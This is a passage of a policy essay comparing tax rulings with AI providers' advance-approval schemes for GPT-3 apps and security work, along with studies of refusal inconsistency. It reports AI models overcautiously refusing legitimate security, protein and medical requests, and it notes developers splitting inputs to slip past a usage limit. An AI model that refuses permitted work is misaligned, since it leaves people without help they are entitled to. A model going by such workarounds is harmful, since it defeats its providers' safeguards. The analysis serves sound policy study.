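Some people think some doubt is useful, because a ruling lets taxpayers go right up to the edge of avoidance. Hubbard suspected that similar thinking was behind HMRC's choice of cases for its advisory panel. The basic model of rulings gives the idea some support for a different reason, since the tax authority in the model collects more tax by leaving companies uncertain.

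The law professor Leigh Osofsky has argued against using uncertainty strategically in tax law, and a calculation of audit risk gives one reason to agree. Suppose Ruth, who passed her second home through a trust purely to save tax, would have a 90 per cent chance of losing if audited. If 1 per cent of cases are audited, her expected bill is £900, or £1,080 with a 20 per cent penalty, against a saving of £100,000. If she is willing to take that risk, doubt about the law will hardly deter her. Martin's expected bill is only £300, but he is much more likely to give up his plan.

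Doubt about whether a tax scheme will fail should deter large companies more, because they expect an audit and may face heavy penalties. But large companies also have the easiest access to rulings, pricing agreements and Britain's new service. Governments have therefore given the most certainty to the taxpayers whom doubt would deter most, while people like Martin still face much of it.

The Tax Justice Network objects to rulings for a different reason, which is the damage that abusive ones do. It regards "tax certainty" as a buzzword that countries and the OECD use to justify rulings despite that damage, and it has asked whether publishing rulings given by a single country would be enough or whether governments should abolish them. Publication would probably make officials more careful, if Givati is right that the IRS hesitates to give one taxpayer an answer that others can cite. That would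 discourage some honest applicants, but a little more caution would have been an improvement in Luxembourg, where officials gave same-day approvals.

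## How AI providers have approved uses in advance

AI providers have also approved customers' plans in advance, usually within days or weeks. From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI reviewed every application that developers built on its models, until it decided that monitoring use afterwards worked better. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced approvals for computer security work, where the same request can come from someone defending a system or someone attacking it.

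### OpenAI's review before launch

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected developers use its GPT-3 models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI required a "production review" before an application could go live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who would use the application.

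OpenAI considered open-endedness a key factor, because spammers could exploit an application that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. Reviewers therefore preferred applications with constraints, such as a length limit, a restriction to one topic or a person who checked the output.

According to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt handbook for developers, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they all worked for the developer. Anyone who launched without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently.

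OpenAI asked on its review form what the application did, who its customers were, how much text they could enter and what the developer would do about misuse. It also asked for a short video of the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically replied within two working days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

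A video is better evidence than a written promise, but developers had to build a working application before they could make one. In the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer worried that OpenAI might reject a storytelling app because of its fantasy violence, and wanted advice before starting work. Advance rulings are meant for people who need an answer before they act. Martin, who wanted to put a house into a trust for his son, would have little use for a ruling he could request only after setting up the trust.

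### Guidelines and grey areas

OpenAI also published guidelines, some very detailed. It sometimes approved summarising tools if users could enter no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user entered or to each request the application sent. After some discussion, the developer concluded it might be acceptable to split a 600-token text into four requests. That would have followed the wording of the limit but probably defeated its purpose, much like what Ruth did with her trust.

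OpenAI's guidelines sorted applications into categories. The example application in *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) was "almost-always approvable" because it answered questions only from a file of prepared answers. The book warned that this did not guarantee approval, and told developers that the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow an application was to go through the review.

Developers wanted more help with doubtful cases. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked OpenAI to publish examples of approved requests, real or invented. Another developer wanted to see refused requests too, and a third could not tell whether a grey-area application was likely to be approved or almost certain to fail. An OpenAI employee answered that safety was the main test and that the company tried to give feedback when it refused. That feedback helped only people who had already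 applied, whereas HMRC's worked examples, whatever their faults, are available to everyone.

### The end of universal review

By November 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API. OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list that month but kept the review.

OpenAI was also learning that it had misjudged some risks. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups that tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected, such as advertising dubious medical products. OpenAI had limited the length of the outputs developers could generate because it feared long pieces of disinformation, but a pilot study found that these limits had little effect on violations.

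OpenAI ended the system in two steps, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022, developers could launch after submitting a form, without waiting for an answer, provided that they complied with the policies and sent OpenAI an identifier for each user, as the form required. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register. It said it would instead monitor for violations, which would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", as quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

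OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applications it approved or refused, or any figures showing that monitoring worked better. Its claim is still plausible, because monitoring shows what users actually do, while a form shows only what the developer says they will do. The spammers, for example, presumably did not disclose their plans on a form.

But monitoring can find a problem only after the developer has spent the money. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers were glad to avoid the delays, but one was wary of spending months on an application and then discovering they had misunderstood the rules. Another proposed an optional "approval in principle" before launch. In Kaplow's terms, OpenAI had moved the decision from before people act to afterwards, which is cheaper for the company and leaves developers with more of the risk.

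OpenAI still decides some cases in advance. Under its policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and so do companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can also exempt a specific partner from certain prohibitions, but only for the approved use and on the approved conditions.

### Approving people who test security

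OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example of why security requests are difficult to judge. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair them or exploit them. The wording is the same either way, so the model has little basis for telling which.

Suppose 10,000 people make such a request in a day and 20 of them mean harm. If the model refuses everyone, 9,980 honest people get no help, and if it helps everyone, it also helps the 20. Now suppose the provider checks identities and work histories, and approves 5,000 of the honest people and one of the 20. The model then refuses 19 people who mean harm, but it also refuses 4,980 honest people, most of whom probably never applied for approval.

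Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Classifiers, which are automated filters that scan requests for signs of misuse, do much of the blocking. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced the Cyber Verification Program to relax these filters for approved customers. Another scheme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to Mythos, its most capable models for security work. On 6 October Anthropic combined the two into a three-tier programme.

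| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
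| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual must prove their identity with a passport or similar document, describe their work and confirm that they meet certain security standards. An organisation must prove that it is a real business. Both must use multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password), and from 15 December 2026 they will need a kind that resists phishing.

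For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past work. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with suitable certificates, and supply a test report, client reference or similar document from the past 12 months. Companies with their own testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test beforehand.

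Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government vet them jointly, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also reported.

### Work for customers

Approval normally covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A company that wants to use the relaxed safeguards for its customers must apply separately for each service or product, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

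The firm in the earlier example sells a tool for testing its clients' network security, and its model won't write code for breaking into a server. If clients can type their own instructions into the tool, Anthropic classes it as an "unconstrained product" and does not yet accept applications for it. The firm could redesign the tool so that clients can't direct the model or see its raw output, but Anthropic approves these constrained products only for defensive work under the lowest tier, which does not cover breaking into servers.

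The firm's remaining choice is to stop selling the tool and have its own staff run the tests with the model, giving each client a finished report. Anthropic calls this a managed service, and it requires Red Team Access and then a second approval. So the programme can help the firm's employees a good deal, but it can't help with the product the firm wanted to sell.

Anthropic's reasons resemble OpenAI's in 2020. It can check a testing firm's identity but knows much less about the firm's clients, any of whom can ask for anything through an open text box. But Anthropic has been widening the programme. In October, according to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it was not yet accepting applications for any customer product.

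### What an approval from Anthropic is worth

In an approval letter of 2 September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that it had adjusted the safeguards for the uses the customer had described. The approval applied to one account and not to any others the customer might own. Anthropic would still block activities it prohibits outright, such as making ransomware. It also warned that approved users might occasionally find legitimate work blocked, and offered a form for reporting this.

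Approved customers must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can avoid this for internal work. The requirement could be awkward for a tester whose contract forbids sharing a client's code.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives customers some protection, since the wording doesn't let Anthropic cancel an approval just because it changed its mind. But Anthropic also decides whether there was a violation, and the October version didn't include this condition. A company can also lose access through a clerical mistake. If it has 75 users on Red Team Access through Anthropic's developer console and adds another, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it removes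 someone.

An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days. In July, Anthropic had offered an appeal form on its page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* and admitted that it expected to refuse some eligible applicants by mistake. A new application may be just as quick as an appeal, but it does not replace a review by someone who did not make the first decision. Britain's new clearance service also lacks such a review.

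### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later made it part of a set of security products called Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds advanced authorised testing and specialised models, and only organisations can apply for it.

OpenAI assesses an applicant's identity, intended work, risks and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A contract or purchase does not guarantee access. OpenAI doesn't let customers use Daybreak in products for their own clients, although it has a separate partner programme for that.

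Even approved customers have to check which model they are using. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses less, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards, so a defensive team must choose between the newer model and the one its approval affects. Anthropic, by contrast, says that its tiers will cover new models as it releases them. Daybreak also has no effect for approved customers until somebody switches it on.

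Apparently before September 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew approval from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. Its troubleshooting page says, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." OpenAI invited these users to reapply under the current requirements but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

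A tax authority that made such a mistake would normally have to honor the ruling for anyone who had already relied on it. The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI, because it did not undo anything people had done with their access, and the IRS also usually revokes a mistaken ruling only for the future. But someone who had accepted a month's work because of the approval would have lost access halfway through. OpenAI could have let people finish their current work unless it had some reason to suspect them.

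### The same six questions

| Question | Typical advance ruling on tax | Anthropic's programme | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | The tax authority | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| What must the applicant disclose? | The material facts of one transaction | Identity, security controls and intended work, plus past work for higher tiers | Identity, capabilities and intended work |
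| Whom does it bind? | The authority | Mostly the applicant | Mostly the applicant |
| Does it reach purpose? | Often not | Yes, indirectly | Yes, indirectly |
| Is it published? | In some countries, without names | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| What ends it? | Wrong or changed facts, new law, expiry | A policy violation or a lapse in security controls | A lapse in account security, a change in eligibility or a finding of misuse |

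The third answer is nearly the reverse of the tax position. An approved security firm promises to retain data, control its devices and not give its customers access. The provider promises to adjust some filters and warns that others may still interfere with the firm's work.

AI providers can check an applicant's purpose better than HMRC can. HMRC won't clear a company's reasons for a loan, partly because the company holds nearly all the evidence and HMRC may not see what happens next. Anthropic can't be sure of a tester's intentions either, but it can keep a record of the tester's requests. If someone who applied to protect a hospital starts attacking a bank, Anthropic may already have the evidence. Keeping this record makes it safer to approve people before knowing exactly what they will do, which is probably the best argument for requiring data retention.

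These approvals therefore resemble a Dutch covenant more than a ruling on a transaction. Under a covenant, the tax authority trusts a company with good controls and checks it less. An approval covers everything a customer does within a tier, so a tester doesn't have to apply again for every job, but it doesn't settle whether any particular job is allowed.

An approval also can't bind a government. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after releasing them, to comply with a presidential directive against their use by foreign nationals. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that Fable had been unavailable for two weeks, and that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, thought almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic's customers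 had done nothing wrong, and as far as they could tell, Anthropic hadn't either. Apple's Irish rulings failed to protect it for a similar reason, though Apple had years to argue its case in court.

### Complaints from people doing honest work

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked a question about the settings of a common programming tool. Helton, who tests companies' defences for a living, applied for approval and got it a few days later. AppSec Santa (2026) complains of a worse case, in which the same coding tool refused to discuss a malicious program that was targeting its users and that the writer wanted help understanding.

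OpenAI has had similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had run into refusals, and that the company designed a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, partly in response.

The providers mostly accept that their safeguards block some legitimate work. Anthropic calls its general safeguards conservative and says it is working to reduce mistaken blocks. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have long made good-faith work harder. They argue that delaying a defender by mistake is less harmful than helping an attacker who might damage a hospital or a power grid. That is a fair reason to accept quite a few mistaken refusals, but it is less persuasive when someone asks for an explanation of an attack that is already under way.

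Errors in the other direction also weaken the defence. Helton found the checks on applicants less than robust, and reports that after approval the model still did a kind of work that Anthropic had said would remain blocked. This was in April, and Anthropic may have fixed it since, because the October programme asks for much more evidence. But if a filter stops an honest question about settings and lets through something on the prohibited list, customers will find it hard to predict from the published categories what will be blocked.

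### Whether approval favours established firms

The providers chose which organisations got early access. Axios counted about 40 with access to Mythos in April 2026, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 more in June. Most other security firms had to wait until October to apply for Mythos. In the meantime, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal.

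The evidence required for Red Team Access also favours established firms. Two good testers who started a company six months ago would fail the one-year requirement, although a recent credit in the company's name for finding a vulnerability would exempt them. Approval is also a selling point. Reclaim Security, a vendor, has advertised its acceptance into Anthropic's programme as an advantage for its customers. A client choosing between two testing firms may reasonably prefer the approved one, even if the other is just as honest and still waiting for an answer.

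Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic (2026) offers free security scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure.

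These are useful answers to the complaint that water companies and volunteer programmers can't afford the best models. They do less for the new testing firm, which needs a way to prove its honesty more than it needs a subsidy. Anthropic's separate route for small firms without a recognised credential is more relevant, but it requires more evidence than the route for established firms and excludes any firm less than a year old. It would also help to let a new firm start with a few supervised jobs and earn full access through a clean record, since the provider already keeps the record.

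### Operators in medicine and law

Anthropic's programme changes only its security safeguards, so a biologist or pharmacist with the same problem can't use it. This raises the question of whether providers should offer approvals more widely.

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a tool that tells nurses how dangerous an overdose is. A person thinking of suicide might ask much the same question as a nurse treating a patient, so the company would like to know beforehand whether the model will answer. A second company wants to help tenants write letters to their landlords, and plans to have a solicitor read one letter in twenty. OpenAI prohibits tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and the company would like to know whether its plan counts as appropriate involvement.

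The second company wants to know how OpenAI's staff will apply a written policy and whether they might close its account. OpenAI could answer in much the same way as a tax authority, because it only has to commit its own staff. The first company wants a promise about what a model will do, which is harder to give because a model may answer a question one day and refuse it the next.

The main argument for wider assurance is that companies spend money before they know whether their use will be allowed. If the hospital company spends £400,000 on its tool and there is a 10 per cent chance that refusals will make it useless, the expected loss is £40,000, so a reliable answer for £5,000 would be a bargain. Without one, cautious companies may stay out of medicine altogether, and these are probably the companies hospitals would most like to buy from.

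But operators can run tests that taxpayers can't. The hospital company can send the model 2,000 realistic questions and count the refusals before it builds anything, whereas Martin can't set up a hundred trial trusts to see which ones HMRC challenges. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends testing an application on a wide range of inputs, though mainly to find out whether people can misuse it. If the model refuses 40 of the 2,000 questions, the company can decide whether nurses would put up with a 2 per cent refusal rate. It may also be able to use another provider's model, but Martin would have to move abroad to come under another tax authority.

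Testing is therefore the best argument against elaborate rulings for most operators, but it has limits. The company learns only how today's model behaves with today's filters, and a provider can change either. Testing may also miss the rare questions that matter most. And a good test score doesn't protect the tenants' company if OpenAI later decides that one letter in twenty was too few.

If 50,000 operators a year asked for approval and each request took an hour, about 30 full-time reviewers could handle them, so cost is a weaker objection than it looks. But an hour isn't long enough to learn much about a product, and the operator can change it the next day. OpenAI's experience before 2022 suggests that a reviewer who reads a form will miss a good deal of the misuse. Approval could also become compulsory in practice, as critics of tax clearances feared, if hospitals refused to buy from anyone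 without it. A provider's staff would then be deciding which medical products people could sell, which is a medical regulator's job.

So there is a reasonable case for providers to offer assurance in other fields, but to give only some of it through individual approvals. A provider could publish worked examples of "appropriate involvement" that cover the doubtful cases, such as the solicitor who reads a sample of the letters, and everyone could use them without applying. Individual approval makes more sense where honest and dangerous requests look alike, the harm could be serious, and the provider can verify who is asking. The overdose tool probably qualifies if only hospital staff can log in.

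### Who pays when a product stops working

At present the operator bears most of the loss. Suppose the hospital tool handles 100,000 questions a year. The operator pays the provider 6p per question, or £6,000, and a hospital group pays the operator £60,000 for the tool. Then the provider tightens a filter, the model starts refusing one question in fifty, and the hospital group cancels.

The provider could refund the 2,000 refused questions for £120. An independent user of Anthropic's coding tool, yurukusa (2026), advises people to ask for this kind of refund when a mistaken block and the restart that follows use up their paid allowance. But the operator has meanwhile lost £54,000 a year, and a refund doesn't help a nurse who needed an answer at three in the morning.

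Making the provider pay the £54,000 would give it a strong reason to avoid careless changes. But the sum is nine times what it earns from this operator in a year, so it would probably raise its prices or stop serving hospitals. It would also have a reason to leave a filter too loose when it discovered a real danger. The operator can reduce the loss by keeping a second provider's model ready, and should have to do so to qualify for full compensation.

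The balance changes if the provider approved the tool beforehand and the operator described it honestly. The provider could then promise to refund a year's fees, or £6,000 here, if it blocks the approved use while the operator is keeping to the conditions. This would be a smaller version of the repayment that Lord Griffiths suggested in the Matrix-Securities case. It wouldn't cover the operator's full loss, but it would cost the provider enough that somebody would check the list of approved uses before tightening a filter.

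Advance notice may help the operator more than money would. OpenAI has given the remaining users of one older security model until February 2027 to move to another. When Anthropic reorganised its programme in October 2026, it let existing members keep using their current models on their existing terms. With the same protection, the operator of a hospital tool would have time to find another model before the change affected nurses, unless the provider had found a danger that required immediate action.

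## Whether a model's variable judgments can honour a ruling

A provider that approves a hospital's overdose tool is making a promise about thousands of future answers. Those answers can vary for four main reasons. The software picks the model's words partly at random, server load changes the model's arithmetic, people phrase the same question differently, and the provider eventually replaces the model.

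### Random sampling

A model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a nurse's question has a 2 per cent chance of getting an apology instead of an answer, about one in fifty nurses who ask it will get the apology. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

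An early random choice in a model's reasoning can decide whether it complies or refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For one prompt, the model complied in all 15 trials when its reasoning began with an attempt to work out how someone might commit identity theft, but consistently refused when its reasoning began with the observation that someone was asking how to commit it.

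Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests did not get the same treatment every time. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while all 15 requests about self-harm were stable. This suggests that models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm, which is also where an operator would most want a ruling.

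Commercial models seem more consistent. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took prompts that six of them had refused, excluding the plainly harmful ones, and sent each four more times. Only 2 to 15 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals, though Jordan treats these figures as rough. So a nurse whose question is refused will usually gain little by asking it again.

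### Server load

At temperature zero the same question ought to get the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

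The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, other customers' traffic can therefore affect which one a nurse sees.

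Engineers can fix the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34 per cent. The slowdown can also affect other customers. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs a fixed order cuts the output of its whole batch by 56 per cent.

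In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found that server load rarely changed a refusal in the small models tested. After checking doubtful cases by hand, Kadadekar put the rate of genuine changes at about 0.16 per cent. When 55 cases that had seemed to change were retested, 22 changed again on ordinary software and none did with the order fixed.

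### Wording

Fixing the arithmetic doesn't help if two nurses phrase a question differently, because the model then gets two different inputs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

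An operator who counts refusals in a test may miss this problem. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found that a model's overall rate of mistaken refusals can hide contradictory decisions on paraphrases of the same request. The hospital company should therefore test many different questions, each phrased in several ways.

### Replacing the model

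*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design, sending each request five times. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same requests, going by the majority of the five trials. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. Its refusal rate on the ordinary proteins was 77 per cent, up from 33. It was no better at catching the most dangerous requests, because the earlier versions already refused all of them.

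For a laboratory that had built its software on Opus 4.6, this was much like a change in the law. A change in the law can end a tax ruling too, but Parliament publishes its changes, and HMRC can't rewrite a statute because it regrets a clearance. An AI provider both gives the approval and changes the model, and it may not know everything it has changed until somebody tests the new version.

A replacement model can also be more permissive. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than the versions they replaced.

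Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that an audit from before such a change no longer describes the model, and that nothing in the audit reveals this. An approval would have the same defect unless it stated which version the provider had tested and when.

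### A thousand steps

Refusals matter more when a model carries out a long job by itself as an agent. Suppose an approved security firm's agent needs 1,000 steps to test a network, and a wrongful refusal at any step stops the job. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

| Chance of a wrongful refusal at each step | Jobs of 1,000 steps that finish | Trials without a refusal needed to show a lower rate |
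|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost none | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |

The last column uses the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the true refusal rate were 0.1 per cent, 3,000 trials in a row would produce no refusals only about 5 per cent of the time, so a firm that sees this result can be fairly confident that the rate is lower.

But real steps aren't independent, because they concern the same network, use the same vocabulary and follow one another in a single conversation. Suppose the firm runs 100 jobs and gets 100 refusals in 100,000 steps, which is still 0.1 per cent. If the refusals fall at random, about 63 jobs stop. If they come in groups of ten because certain networks contain something that looks suspicious, only ten jobs stop. The firm would prefer the second case, but its agent can't complete those ten jobs just by trying again.

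Earlier messages can also raise or lower how often a model gives an opinion. Jordan asked nine models for opinions such as which advertising agency was most complacent about problems it had long known about. Claude Opus 5 gave an opinion 29 per cent of the time when such a request was the first message, and 66 per cent of the time when it followed a more extreme version, which Claude usually refused at least in part. Starting with the more extreme version lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 25 per cent to under 2 per cent.

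Clustering also weakens the test in the table, because three jobs of 1,000 steps provide 3,000 trials but cover only three networks. The firm would do better to count whole jobs. It would need 29 jobs without a refusal to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one job in ten will stop.

### What a specification means to different models

A model can also refuse an approved request because it misreads the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote over 300,000 questions that force a choice between two worthwhile values. More than 70,000 of them drew substantially different responses from most of the twelve models tested.

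Zhang and colleagues also gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge 5,000 responses by OpenAI's own models. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of them. If each judge had criticised responses at random, but as often as it actually did, they would have agreed on about half. One response gave a simplified explanation of how a bank might assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational, while OpenAI's o3 objected that it lacked a warning that the model was not a licensed financial professional. The company that wants to help tenants write letters could easily run into the same disagreement.

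In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found that models disagreed more when applying vaguer rules. They adapted 56 rules from an Anthropic constitution and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, in more than half the conversations, at least one model disagreed with the others. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations. Telling all five models to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly, usually reduced disagreement, though by much more for some rules than others.

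These results probably overstate the problem for an ordinary operator. Zhang and colleagues designed their questions to be hard, and a hospital will use one provider's model, not a panel of five. Models also agree more on some practical tasks. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that different models made highly consistent decisions about which posts broke a content policy. But the two foundation models in the study never cited 37 per cent of the policy's rules, so someone who relied on one of those rules could not be sure it had any effect.

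Even a single model may interpret the same text inconsistently. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies without changing their meaning and found that some of the models' verdicts still changed. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can say how an ordinary person would understand a legal text, a task some American judges have given them. The models' answers were not robust and matched people's answers moderately at best.

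People disagree too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators who judged whether an AI agent had followed a policy agreed 65 to 74 per cent of the time, about as often as the three models that judged the Model Spec. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and the annotators were not tax officials. But officials and judges also disagree, as they did over the Matrix-Securities scheme and PepsiCo's payments.

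### Why a ruling works anyway

A tax ruling can bind officials who disagree with it. Suppose ten inspectors read Martin's plan for his house, and six would accept it while four would call it abusive. Without a ruling, the outcome depends on which inspector handles his file. If one of the six gives him a binding ruling, the other four have to follow it even though they still think it is wrong. The ruling commits the authority, which can order its staff to follow it, and a court can enforce it.

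He and colleagues also note that the legal system limits inconsistency through precedent, appeals and guidance from government agencies. They find nothing comparable in the usual methods of training a model on written principles.

The inconsistency of models is not in itself a good argument against giving operators rulings. The difficulty is making the commitment take effect when the model decides. An inspector who doubts Martin's ruling can read the letter, and her manager can stop her before she sends a bill. If she sends it anyway, Martin can appeal before he loses the money for good. By contrast, a model's refusal reaches the nurse within seconds, and probably nobody at the provider sees it. So besides signing a ruling, the provider has to build the commitment into the model or the software around it.

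A perfectly consistent model could still fail to honour a ruling. With temperature set to zero and the order of floating-point additions fixed, it might refuse the same approved question every time.

### Settings on the account

A provider can keep a commitment most reliably through the software outside the model. It can switch off a filter for an approved account, and ordinary code will apply that setting to every request. When Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's filter blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Switching off the filter could therefore affect only about half of these blocks and refusals. It would affect a smaller share with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Jordan counted 146 blocks and 1,029 refusals by the model.

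### Permissions that the model reads

To reduce the model's own refusals, the provider could add a notice to each request saying that it has approved this tool to answer hospital staff's questions about overdoses, and train the model to respect such notices. But anyone can type that they have approval, so the notice would have to go somewhere that only the provider's software can write.

Models don't reliably respond to a claim of authority in the intended way. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more questions about criminal cases when the prompt said it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of the general instructions that precede a request. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 points. None of these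 instructions carried the provider's authority, and training might make a real notice from the provider much more effective.

Even a well-trained model would have to weigh the notice against the rest of the request, so training can make a refusal rare but can't rule one out. Zhang and colleagues found that the Model Spec's principle of assuming good intentions often conflicted with its safety restrictions, and a permission could conflict with those restrictions in the same way.

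### Fixed versions

A provider could let an approved operator keep using the model version it tested. This would protect the operator against a change like the one from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but only until the provider retires that version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, whereas a British clearance for a large project can last five years.

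A fixed version of a model may also behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one in June and August 2026 and concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". At a low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in June and in none in August. The software that runs the model had apparently changed, and customers have no setting that controls it.

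When a provider must retire a model version, it can at least test the replacement on approved uses. *RADE* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of past requests and measuring the share whose outcome changes with each update. Suppose the hospital company supplies 2,000 questions. The old model refuses 40 of them. The new one answers 10 of those 40 but refuses 30 others, for a total of 60 refusals. The refusal rate has risen by only one percentage point, but the outcome has changed for 2 per cent of the questions, and the provider can review the 30 new refusals before nurses encounter them. This would make replacement more like legislation with a consultation period, though the test can't reveal a refusal that none of the 2,000 questions would trigger.

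### Past decisions

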